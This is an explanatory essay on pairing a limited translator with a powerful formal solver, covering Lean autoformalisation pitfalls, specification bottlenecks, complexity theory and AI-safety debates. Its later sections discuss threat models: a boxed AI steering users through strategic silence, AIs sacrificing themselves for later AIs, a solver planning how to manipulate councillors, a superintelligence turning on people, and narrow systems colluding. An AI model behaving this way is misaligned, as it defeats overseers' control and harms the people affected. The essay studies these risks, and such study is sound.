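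The textbook starts with a computer program that lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, each with whole-number coefficients and the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. For a chosen number e, the textbook defines nₑ as the least natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers (0, 1, 2, …). It then sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

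The algebra is trivial, but it assumes that rₑ exists. It does exist for the polynomial 2x₁ + 2x₂ − n. When n is 0, the equation has the solution x₁ = x₂ = 0. When n is 1, it has no solution, because the first two terms always add up to an even number. So nₑ is 1, rₑ is ½, and both sides of the author's identity equal 2¼. But in the example Bastounis and colleagues use, x₁ + x₂ − n, there is a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0. So nₑ and rₑ do not exist, and the remark does not apply.

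Lean can still accept a translation of the remark. Its library function sInf returns the least member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translator that uses it will silently give nₑ the value 0 and rₑ the value 1, and Lean will confirm the identity, which holds for every number. A faithful translation would imply that some n has no solution, which is false, so a faithful translator must decline this passage. A translator that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it may stop at the faulty version.

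Bastounis and colleagues prove that when k is at least 9, no machine could work out, for every e, whether to translate or decline. Their proof starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this in every case. Later mathematicians showed how to turn a program and an input into a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops on that input, and nine unknowns are enough. For a suitable polynomial, "the equation has no solution for n" means that a certain program runs forever on input n, and "nₑ exists" means that it runs forever on at least one input.

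A translator with a device that solves the halting problem could check whether a program stops on input 0, then input 1, and so on. If the program runs forever on some input, the translator will eventually find it. But if the program stops on every input, the checks never end, and the translator never reaches the verdict that it should decline. No other way of using the device would settle every case. Bastounis and colleagues make the problem harder without limit by adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition. They call faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem" because a translator that always gave the right verdict would have to solve problems at every level of an infinite hierarchy that starts with the halting problem.

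This worst-case result rules out a method that works for every e, but particular cases can be easy, as both polynomials above are. Similarly, programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, despite the halting problem. Few real textbooks would contain such a passage, because mathematicians normally show that an object exists before they reason about it.

The theorem also assumes that the translator must always reach a verdict. A more cautious translator could require a proof that nₑ exists and decline to give a verdict without one. It would decline some sound passages, but it would never fail in this way. It could even send the existence question to the solver, since that question is a formal problem.

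The theorem applies to every algorithm, so a general agent faces the same barrier as a weak translator. People have no general method for deciding such cases either. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a stronger translator would let the pair do more, since the missing knowledge is about numbers rather than people. The example is more useful in practice as another case in which Lean accepts an unfaithful statement, this time in school algebra. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the formal proof back into English does not settle whether the statement is faithful, because someone then has to check the second translation too.

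### Reports from companies that verify software

Many people who prove software correct for a living said in 2026 that the hard part of their work was changing. Tolmach and Klaus write that, as proofs get easier to produce, "the bottleneck has moved to specification, modeling, and choosing the right abstractions". AI can already help find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, had a Claude model formalise one of the company's software packages, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. But to show that no bugs remain, someone has to define what correct behaviour is.

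Tolmach and Klaus illustrate the work with a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before a prover can contribute anything, someone must choose which property to prove, such as that the program never touches memory it shouldn't, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one stalled user cannot block all the others. Someone must also decide whether a request for memory can fail and which operations happen in a single uninterruptible step.

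They also describe tests of language models on existing software. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps several machines in agreement using an algorithm called Raft. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Formal models written by leading language models scored close to 100 per cent on syntax and about 46 per cent on agreement with the real code. These figures are evidence of poor translation, but engineers can detect such errors by running the code and comparing its behaviour with the formal model. They can't run a similar test when the model is meant to capture a person's intentions.

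The Galois essay uses a story to illustrate a deeper problem. Aliens threaten to destroy humanity unless it delivers a fully verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. The author thinks humanity would survive, with enormous effort, because specialists have already verified another compiler and know how to approach the task. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, humanity would not survive, because nobody can state formally what a browser is.

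The company learned this from PDF, which has a well-maintained public standard. Its engineers spent several years writing a formal description of the format, working closely with the association responsible for the standard. Many PDF files break the rules slightly. Users blame the reading program when a file won't open, so each program's makers have it repair faulty files in their own way. The engineers could not classify most files in a large collection as either good or bad. Their finished description matched neither what real programs do nor what the engineers thought those programs should do.

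The essay also recounts typical meetings with clients. A client asked for a specification may produce two slides or 7,000 pages of prose. Often the client has never considered whether the system should allow a particular behaviour until someone asks. As the author puts it, "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." A better translator would not help much here, because there is no settled intention to translate.

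This is the best practical evidence that translation sets the limit, and the problem affects the translator-solver pair more than its rivals. Programmers built today's browsers without a complete formal specification, and a general agent that writes code can work the same way. A solver that accepts only formal problems can't, but it could still work from partial specifications, such as a rule that the browser must never corrupt memory. Galois recommends looking for more partial specifications, which are useful immediately and don't require a complete description of the system.

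Both companies stand to gain if customers believe that proofs are easy to produce and specifications are scarce. Runtime Verification, which employs Tolmach and Klaus, recommends in *AI is making software harder to secure* that people write specifications as a defence against AI-assisted attackers, and adds that it has done this work for years. Galois advertises a service that uses AI to generate specifications from unstructured documents. But Galois has little to gain from reporting that its own PDF project failed, or from telling customers that most of their systems may be impossible to specify, so those parts of its essay deserve more trust.

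Not all practitioners describe the bottleneck the same way. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* agrees that AI has made proofs abundant, but says the remaining difficulty is that verification tools fit together poorly. For example, the programming language C has dozens of incompatible formal accounts, so engineers cannot easily combine proofs about different components. The paper proposes a shared formal meaning for each major language and translation between languages with an accompanying proof. Such translation starts from code with exact rules, so it could suit a human-blind solver very well.

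### Solving a problem and understanding it

Even a faithful translation followed by a valid proof may deliver less than people wanted. Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (11 September 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim of conceptual understanding.

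Their reason is that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, often for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. If a machine produces a stream of true-or-false verdicts, the problems are solved, but that process may never happen. The signatories fear that this could even destroy a source of new ideas.

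For a translator-solver pair, this moves the limit to the read-back. A solver can produce a correct proof of a famous conjecture, but if mathematicians wanted the conjecture proved for the methods the proof would contain, the translator has to find those methods and explain them. Bastounis and colleagues made the same point about the Riemann hypothesis in October 2026, a month before its proof appeared. They thought a correct but incomprehensible Lean proof would be worth less than one people could follow, since mathematicians are unlikely to read millions of lines of code. A weak translator seems badly suited to finding and explaining the methods in such a proof. However, their declaration is about AI companies' race to solve problems and offers no evidence on how well any translator explains proofs.

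Other mathematicians disputed the declaration within days. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that understanding has always been partial. Mathematicians regularly build on theorems whose proofs they don't fully understand, he says, so a machine-checked proof gives them one more tool. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities have rewarded producing papers for decades.

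Nguyen works for one of the competing companies, but his point holds for anyone who wants to use a theorem. An engineer who needs to know whether a machine has an optimal setting can act on a checked answer without following the proof, but a number theorist who hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would yield a new method still needs someone to find that method in it.

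## The case that a modest translator is enough

People who think a modest translator is enough agree that somebody has to state each problem before a solver can work on it. They deny that this always takes much skill, or that anyone has to redo it for every request.

### Short statements and long proofs

Kleppmann argued in December 2025 that most developers don't prove their software correct because bugs cost them less, on average, than a proof would. Proofs are expensive because they are long, as seL4's was, and because few people can write them (only a few hundred in the world, by Kleppmann's "wild guess"). Language models suit this work because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof they produce, and they can try again. If proofs become cheap, developers can afford to verify far more software. They still have to write the specifications, but Kleppmann considers that far easier than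 writing the proofs. Kleppmann suspects that the main obstacle will soon be persuading people that formal methods have become practical.

The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls a similar division of work "vericoding". A person writes the specification, an AI writes the program and its proof, and the person needs only a small proof checker.

The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case of a short statement with a long proof. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, part of a collection of formal conjectures, gives the statement from Mathlib. With different letters, it is:

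∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 → (¬∃ k : ℕ, z = −2 * (k + 1)) → z ≠ 1 → z.re = 1/2

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number z, and z is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of z is ½. Alpöge's proof of this one-line statement took 17 million lines. According to MathWorld's *Riemann Hypothesis*, an attempt to write the argument out in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. Five days after the announcement, another team released a version with 76,149 lines of code, which shortened the proof by a factor of more than 200 without changing the statement.

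But Kleppmann compares specifications with proofs written by hand, and the argument depends on people no longer having to write those proofs. Being easier than a handwritten proof doesn't make a specification easy. Kleppmann accepts that the challenge will move to defining the specification correctly, and that reading or writing one takes expertise and careful thought. Mathlib's line is also short only because somebody had already defined riemannZeta.

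A short statement can also be the wrong one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the blogger counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

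These figures don't amount to a 13 per cent error rate in translation, because OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems. The blogger's impression is that the company published the code before finishing some of it. Still, a reader could easily mistake a valid proof of the corollary for a proof of the conjecture. An expert can catch that mistake by comparing two statements, without reading a proof. That supports Kleppmann's view that translation errors are manageable, as long as someone competent reads the formal statement.

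### How a simple program can use a powerful solver

Pairing a weak machine with a powerful one is a standard idea in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. An oracle machine is an ordinary program that can send questions to an imaginary device, the oracle, which answers each one at once. The simplest way to use an oracle is a reduction, in which the program rewrites its problem as a question the oracle can answer and returns the result.

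Suppose a printer wants to colour a map of Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg in red, green and blue, with no two neighbours the same colour. Each of these countries borders the other three. The printer has an oracle that only solves satisfiability problems. Given a list of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, it determines whether the variables can be set to meet every condition.

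The program creates three variables for each country, such as "Belgium is red", "Belgium is green" and "Belgium is blue". It then writes two kinds of condition:

- For each country, at least one of its three variables is true.
- For each pair of neighbours and each colour, the two variables for that colour are not both true.

This gives 12 variables and 22 conditions, four of the first kind and 18 of the second. The program doesn't have to forbid a country from having two colours. If a solution makes Belgium both red and green, none of its neighbours is red or green, so the printer can use either. Here the oracle's answer is no, because four countries that all touch each other need four colours. If the printer leaves out Luxembourg, the program writes nine variables and 12 conditions, and the answer is yes. To find a colouring, the program can query the oracle again with the extra condition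 "Belgium is red", keep the condition if the answer is still yes, and go on to the next country.

A beginner could write this program, and it contains no method for colouring maps. For n countries and m borders, it writes 3n variables and n + 3m conditions, so a map ten times as large takes about ten times as much translation, but the difficulty of solving it may grow much faster.

The same trick works widely. NP is the class of problems for which a machine can check a proposed solution efficiently, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability. Roughly, the program that checks a solution runs for a limited number of steps, and conditions on true-or-false variables can describe each step. Any setting that meets all the conditions then corresponds to a solution the program would accept.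 Computer scientists therefore call satisfiability NP-complete. A year later Richard Karp showed that many other well-known problems are also NP-complete, including map colouring with three colours.

A very limited translator can be enough for a translator-solver pair, because the rewritten problem has a solution exactly when the original one does. With a perfect satisfiability solver and a simple rewriting program for each type of problem, the pair could solve every problem in NP, and a cleverer translator would not let it solve any more.

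People already work this way with imperfect solvers. *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* lists circuit testing, packaging design and financial trading among the uses. It also describes how Bill Cook and his colleagues looked for the shortest walk through 49,687 British pubs. The number of possible routes has more than 211,000 digits, but they found one of about 64,000 kilometres and proved that no shorter one exists.

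The best objection to this argument is that a reduction starts from a problem that is already formal, and the pub walk illustrates this too. The team's first list had only 24,727 pubs, because they had left some out to keep the problem manageable. After newspapers covered the route, many people complained that their favourite pubs were missing. A better solver could not have satisfied them, because their complaint was about the list. Cook's theorem likewise applies only when a program can check the answer. No program can check whether residents will enjoy living with a street plan, so there is nothing to reduce.

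A clumsy translator could also turn an easy problem into a hard formula. One commenter on Computational Complexity's 2024 blog post *rethinking hueristica* notes that some small formulas defeat the best satisfiability solvers, and that people who encode real problems would avoid such patterns. But the clumsy formula is still formal, so a strong solver might be able to rewrite it without help.

### A world where P equals NP

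*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five possible worlds that differ in how hard NP problems are. The one that best suits a modest translator is Algorithmica, where P equals NP and computers can find solutions about as easily as they can check them. Programmers there would only state "the properties that a desired output should have" instead of writing instructions. Chip designers would get perfect layouts as soon as they gave a criterion for comparing layouts. Computers would find a proof of any theorem in roughly the time it takes to write it down.

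Impagliazzo also describes a way to avoid writing some specifications. People in Algorithmica could collect examples of an expert's decisions and ask for the simplest program that reproduces them. With enough correct and incorrect sentences, a computer could learn English grammar without anyone writing down the rules. A city could do the same with transit plans that its residents liked and disliked, and the translator would have little to write. But the resulting program would be a model of the residents' judgement. The solver that found it would no longer be human-blind, so the city would have given up the design's main safety feature.

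In Heuristica, the second world, hard NP problems exist but are so hard to find that people rarely meet one. The time needed to solve a problem may then depend on how long it took to think up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution suggests the next problem. The first problem takes time T to think up and 2T to solve. The second has then taken 3T to think up, so it takes 6T to solve, and the total roughly triples with each new problem. Ten problems in a row would take about 59,000 times as long as thinking up the first. A solver that seemed almost perfect on single questions could still be too slow for a long line of research.

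In the other three worlds, people can easily produce hard problems. Pessiland has them but no useful cryptography. Minicrypt has digital signatures, and private codes for people who already share a secret. In Cryptomania, strangers can also agree on a secret over an open line. Most experts think we live in Cryptomania, according to *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*.

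Whether P equals NP was still unsettled in late November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported being 96 per cent confident that they differ. That figure had dropped from 97 to 95 per cent when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how long satisfiability problems must take. It rose by a point when both companies proved VP≠VNP, an algebraic relative of P≠NP. So we probably don't live in Algorithmica, the world where P equals NP. But the case for a modest translator requires only a solver that does well on the problems people actually have, and today's solvers already handle many of those.

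### Checking a solver that nobody trusts

A proof assistant lets people rely on a solver they neither trust nor understand, and the checking is fast. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that another can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Such checks have a good record so far. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) noted on 20 November that mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked Lean certificates but none that had them.

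Interactive proofs extend this to answers that may have no short written proof. A weak verifier exchanges messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. In a standard example, the prover claims that two diagrams of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one diagram, relabels its dots at random and asks the prover which diagram it picked. If the diagrams differ, the prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from the labels, the relabelled copy could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The verifier only has to toss coins and shuffle labels, yet a false claim has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds.

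With random questions like these, an efficient verifier can get reliable answers to every problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, including perfect play in many games. Without randomness, the verifier could get reliable answers only to problems in NP.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this result to a "boxed" AI, sealed off like Alice's theorem-proving machine on the Moon. The AI plays the prover, and only the verifier's yes or no leaves the box. Users can still get a complete design by asking a series of questions. They ask whether a design exists whose description is shorter than a million bits, then half a million, and so on until they know the shortest length. Then they ask whether the alphabetically first description of that length begins with 1,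 then whether it begins with 10, and so on until they have the whole description. Only one design fits these questions, so the AI cannot choose one that suits its own purposes. An earlier post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, estimates that a cleverer series could extract a proof a trillion symbols long in about 80 questions.

An AI in such a box can still refuse to answer. The earlier post relied on rewards and punishments to prevent this, but after commenters argued that AIs might sacrifice themselves to help later ones, its author added a note saying that the scheme does not work at all. The later post treats strategic silence as a potentially fatal problem because an AI could steer its users by choosing which questions to answer.

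The boxed-solver proposal also doesn't settle who writes the specification. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* identifies the lack of "a mathematical definition of the questions that we want to solve" as its main obstacle. Its most ambitious example is a machine built from individual molecules. Engineers might be able to specify such a machine formally, since mathematical laws describe physics and chemistry, but the post leaves open how hard this would be and how much of the design work it would leave to the AI. Paul Christiano's older post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, assumes that researchers already have an automatic test for whether an AI is friendly.

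An answer can be dangerous even if the AI has no influence on it. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* raises the possibility that nearly every drug that cures cancer would also wipe out humanity. In that case, if the specification requires only that the drug cure cancer, the first such drug in alphabetical order would probably wipe out humanity too.

The later post lists tasks that a boxed solver could almost certainly do, including proving theorems, designing software and hardware to a specification, and finding security flaws. It calls them "probably not pivotal", but by Bob's demanding standard, a pivotal task must protect the world from other dangerous AI systems.

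### Writing a definition once and using it many times

If a good translation takes a lot of work, people can write it once, carefully, and reuse it. *Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean* (2025) describes the definition of the zeta function that Mathlib uses. Mathlib also contains proofs of known facts about the function, such as Euler's product formula, and some of these proofs would probably have failed if the definition were wrong. The library's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was in place more than a year before Alpöge's proof. The original proof and the shorter versions all used that statement, so none of them needed a new translation.

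The saving is easy to work out. Let F be the hours that experts spend on writing and checking a library of definitions, m the hours it then takes to state each query, and w the hours each query would take from scratch. For n queries, the library is cheaper when F + n × m < n × w, which means

n > F / (w − m).

Suppose a bus company spends 2,000 hours writing a library of timetable rules. Each query then takes half an hour, compared with four and a half hours from scratch. The library saves four hours per query, so the company breaks even after 2,000 / 4 = 500 queries.

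| Queries | Hours per query with the library | Hours per query from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.5 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2,000 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 4.5 |

The library may also prevent mistakes. If a translation from scratch is wrong 20 per cent of the time and one that uses the library only 2 per cent, and each mistake wastes 20 hours, the library saves another 3.6 hours per query. The company then breaks even after about 263 queries. These numbers are invented, but a library that thousands of people use can save more time than experts spend building it. The translator also has an easier job, because it can choose a vetted statement and fill in the details. If the library contains the correct version of the extreme value theorem, the translator does not have to write it and risk producing the trivial version C.

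One bad definition spoils every answer that depends on it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the bus company's library has such a fault. Over 10,000 queries, the expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000 × 20 = 2,000 hours, as long as the library took to write. The company should be willing to spend up to another 2,000 hours to remove the risk. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues (2026), all experts in formal proof, raise a similar worry about calls to formalise all of mathematics as quickly as possible. They support a large, coordinated effort but think a careless one would probably do lasting damage.

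A sound definition can also mislead someone who uses it outside its range. Google DeepMind's collection deliberately leaves out the extended Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a family of related functions called Dedekind zeta functions. Mathlib defines these as infinite sums, which are correct only where the sums converge. Elsewhere Lean gives the sum the value 0, so the functions appear to have zeros that they don't have, and the obvious formal version of the hypothesis is provably false. A weak translator that copied the line for the Riemann hypothesis and swapped in a Dedekind zeta function would produce this false statement. Recognising the error takes some number theory as well as skill with Lean.

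### Which tasks suit a modest translator

The four arguments depend on different features of a task, and some tasks have all of them.

| Task | Easy to state? | Can a machine check the answer? | Can people reuse the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known conjecture | Yes, if the library has the definitions | Yes | Yes, for new proofs and related problems |
| Weekly timetables or chip layouts | Yes, once someone chooses the criterion | Yes | Yes, with new data |
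| A compiler or cryptographic library | No, but experts know how | Yes | Yes, for each new version |
| A new molecular machine | Unclear | Only against a model of the physics | In part |
| A street plan that residents will enjoy | No | No | Hardly |

For conjectures, timetables and standard software, a modest translator could be enough if it can pick the right statement from a library, fill in the data and decline when nothing fits. People would have to write the difficult specifications, but this would be practical because each one would serve many queries. For new physical devices, a formal model may leave out an important effect, as in the cancer example, and only experiments would reveal it.

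None of the arguments helps much with the street plan, even though, like a timetable, it involves many choices, a limited budget, and people who have to live with the result. A bus company can change its criterion after a bad week and run the solver again, but a town that leaves something out of its street plan may have to live with the mistake for decades.

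## The case that raising the limit rebuilds a general AI

A town could get a better street plan by improving the translator. People who hold the third view agree, but they worry about the abilities this would require. To write the specification, the translator would have to predict which streets residents will avoid after dark, how shopkeepers will react to losing their parking, and which complaints will fade after a month. A system that can predict all this could also work out how to get a bad plan past the council.

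The argument has four premises:

1. Many of the most valuable requests are hard to state, so a weak translator puts most of their value out of reach, however strong the solver is.
2. Only a system with a broad understanding of people and the world can state those requests correctly.
3. A system with that understanding can also make plans and pursue them.
4. A system that understands people, can plan and has a very strong solver is about as dangerous as a general agent.

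If all four are true, the designers must either keep the translator weak and accept a low limit on the solver's usefulness, or strengthen it and bring back the danger they wanted to avoid.

Kleppmann and others who think a modest translator is enough reject premise 1, because they see plenty of value in tasks that are easy to state. People who would build a separate translator for each field, or leave the hardest statements to human experts, reject premise 2. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues reject premise 3 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), because they think a machine can understand people without pursuing goals of its own. Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who made the counting argument about bits, comes closest to rejecting premise 4. In February 2021 he discussed human models with Garrabrant (transcript in Bensinger 2021, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*).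 He accepted that a system whose task is close to manipulation is harder to oversee, but was fairly optimistic that people could oversee one.

### Choosing which theorems to ask for

The 2023 proposal for ZFCbot, the frozen theorem prover that a language model queries, led to a short argument about premises 2 and 3. The language model would learn from mathematics papers how ordinary writing corresponds to formal statements. It would learn from discussions of politics and economics when to send the prover a small problem in game theory. As a test, the proposer would keep logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, out of the training data and then ask the system for a paper on it. If that paper was about as good as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's own, researchers could use the system to speed up their work on AI safety.

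The commenter who distrusted the language model because it has to come up with the theorems described how it might go wrong. A model that has learned to continue papers written up to 2023 would predict that a 2023 paper on AI safety would fail, as all the others had. To get a better result, users might ask for a textbook from 2045, and the model would have to predict the future of mathematics. If it inferred that only AIs could have written such a book by then, it would try to write what those AIs would write. If it predicted that they would be hostile, it might write a harmful book, although nobody had given it a harmful goal. The commenter added that hostile AIs would probably not bother to write textbooks on AI safety, which makes this outcome less likely.

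The proposer replied that training would give the model little reason to develop such detailed ideas about future AIs. Suppose the model assigns a probability of ½ to a real solution following a request for one. When no solution follows, its loss is −log₂(½) = 1 bit higher than that of a perfect prediction. Such requests are rare in the training data, so predicting them better would reduce the total loss very little. The proposer wanted the model, with its shallow rules, to be "highly optimized, but not particularly optimizing". Researchers would ask it only about known chunks of the larger problem, such as tools for looking inside an AI. The institute could write each paper itself in a year, but the system would produce several an hour.

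This is a good reply for a model that only learns to predict text, but it is weaker for one that developers also reward for getting results, because planning can then earn a reward. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that a model of human text has no goals of its own, but that developers usually make it goal-directed through later training. The shallow rules also depend on people who know the field well enough to divide the problem into chunks. Those people would be doing much of the formulation that premise 2 assigns to the translator.

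The proposer also considered whether the language model could get a dangerous planner out of ZFCbot by asking what a superintelligence would do. The language model would have to invent the superintelligence's code and include it in the question. Even then, a million-symbol proof that followed the code step by step could cover only about a million steps. A weak translator is therefore unlikely to create a powerful agent by accident. A translator strong enough to write the code itself would be dangerous even without the solver.

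One option in the proposal, training ZFCbot on the questions the language model keeps sending it, would weaken the separation between the two systems. This would probably make ZFCbot better at useful problems. But the proposer noted that it would also let data pass between the systems, and ZFCbot could gradually learn from the questions about the people who ask them.

### What overseers gain and lose

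Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed since the 2019 post with Kumar. By 2021 it was the limit on what overseers can detect inside a system. Garrabrant thought 20 years of work might let researchers distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. Overseers could then enforce a ban on all thinking about people, but not a ban on manipulation alone.

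This is a better argument for a human-blind solver than a general worry about manipulation, and it also supports premise 4. A translator that could specify a good street plan would have to think about people constantly, so overseers could not apply the simple ban to it.

Human-blindness also limits the feedback overseers can give. They often want to judge how a system reasons as well as its results, but their judgements carry information about themselves, as Shah came to accept during the conversation. Shah guessed that such feedback might increase the information about people tenfold for a system that does physics, but admitted that the number was made up. For a system that does sales or marketing, the increase might be 1 per cent, because the task already involves so much information about people. Without this feedback, a system has to discover how to reason by something like evolution,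 and may end up reasoning in ways that people cannot follow. This matters more when the solver designs a drug and the formal model leaves out some of its effects than when the solver only proves theorems, since Lean can check a proof however the solver found it.

Shah also doubted that blindness would protect people from an extremely capable solver. He mostly accepted the safety case for a system somewhat smarter than people, which probably could not deceive its makers without knowing anything about them. But a far smarter system with goals might seek more resources, and so have a reason to learn about the outside world. It could then learn about people very quickly and turn against them. At that level, Shah found a science system without human models much scarier than one trained to help people. This concern matters for the translator-solver pair because its designers hope to make the solver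 as strong as they like.

Neither researcher had experiments to settle the matter, and both thought that using only science systems that don't model people was unlikely to work. Garrabrant wanted people to investigate the plan anyway, because the alternatives also looked bad. Shah preferred to improve the oversight of systems that do model people.

Kumar and Garrabrant wrote in their 2019 post that developers should model people very well if doing so is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. A weak translator is an awkward compromise by that standard, because it models people but not well.

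### Understanding people is different from planning

Premise 3 treats domain knowledge (such as how residents use their streets) and planning skill (the ability to find a series of steps that leads to a goal) as if they always came together. Existing and proposed systems combine them in different ways.

| System | Knowledge of people | Skill at planning |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program | None | High, but only in chess |
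| Human-blind solver | None | High, on formal problems |
| Model trained only to predict human text | Broad | Some, when a user asks it to imitate a planner |
| General agent | Broad | High |

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts: the actions open to a system, its drive towards goals, and its intelligence, including knowledge and reasoning. They claim a system needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. They also argue a system can model agents without being one, much as a historian can explain a military campaign without commanding an army. LawZero, a non-profit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, applies this argument to understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope".

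But knowledge and planning are not completely separate. Bengio and colleagues describe planning as a kind of reasoning that predicts which actions will succeed. A system that predicts well enough can therefore produce a plan whenever somebody asks for one. Kumar and Garrabrant were concerned that a system may have to search for good ways of reaching people's goals in order to predict what those people will do, and that parts of it could start to behave like agents. They thought this added only a small risk.

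A translator can state one theorem without planning, and a fixed routine can handle some series of questions, like the one that coloured the map country by country. A large request takes more planning. To design a bus network, the translator may have to ask whether any network fits the budget, study the answer, change the conditions and ask again. If nobody can write a routine for this in advance, the translator has to plan its own questions.

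The translator may not need to plan anything else, because the solver can do that. Suppose a translator can predict how each of nine councillors responds to different arguments. It could write these predictions as a formal model and have the solver find the shortest series of messages that would get five of them to vote yes. The solver would receive only variables and conditions, but its answer would be a plan for manipulating the council. Premise 3 can therefore be true of the pair even if the translator is a poor planner.

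The pair has one protection that a general agent may lack, because the translator has to write down its question. A reviewer could reject any question that contains a model of the councillors. But the question about the street plan also has to contain a model of people, including how residents travel and what they dislike. The reviewer would have to judge whether that model was there to serve the residents or to manipulate them. Garrabrant thought overseers could not make that distinction inside an AI. Making it should be easier in a short written question than inside a neural network, but the questions may not stay short.

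### A separate translator for each domain

One way to avoid the dilemma is to build many narrow translators. A translator for chip layouts would know about chips and one for drainage would know about drains, but neither would know much about people. *RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that's good)* makes a commercial case for a similar approach, in which AI labs build careful tests for one problem at a time and train a model to do well on them. Bengio and colleagues also think that narrow systems might be safe to use, especially if developers limit both what the systems know and what they can do, but they warn that several narrow systems could collude.

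The main drawback is that some requests belong to more than one field. A reader who objected to the commercial proposal gave the example of a plumbing robot and an electrician robot that were trained separately, so neither can deal with a tap that gives people electric shocks. With n fields there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could cause such a problem, so 10 fields have 45 pairs and 50 fields have 1,225. The street plan involves transport, drainage, shops and policing. A program that chose the right translators and settled conflicts between them would need a broad understanding of all four, which the separation was supposed to avoid. The same reader pointed out that if developers use a few very large fields instead, they are close to building a general AI again.

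A commenter on the Garrabrant and Shah transcript suggested a different kind of narrow system, one that would understand people only as well as a five-year-old does but could handle physical tasks of any complexity. Such a translator might know that residents dislike noise but not know how to flatter a councillor. The commenter did not explain how to train it, and it would probably misunderstand many requests from adults.

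Much of the safety gain should remain in fields that have little to do with people. Shah, too, favoured pushing AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. But narrowness alone does not make a translator safe. One that specialised in election campaigns would have exactly the knowledge that makes manipulation easier.

### A strong translator that only predicts

Developers could instead let the translator learn as much as possible about people but give it no goals and no way to act. LawZero is trying to build such a system, called Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the system's central part, the Predictor, receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. For example, it might return 0.05 for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

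Two features of the Predictor's training are meant to keep goals out. First, LawZero separates established facts from records of what people have said before using either for training. If a resident writes "We must have a bypass", the Predictor learns that the resident wrote this and has to explain why, rather than learning to demand bypasses itself. Second, the training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Such rewards could teach it to make its own predictions come true, a danger LawZero compares to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match.

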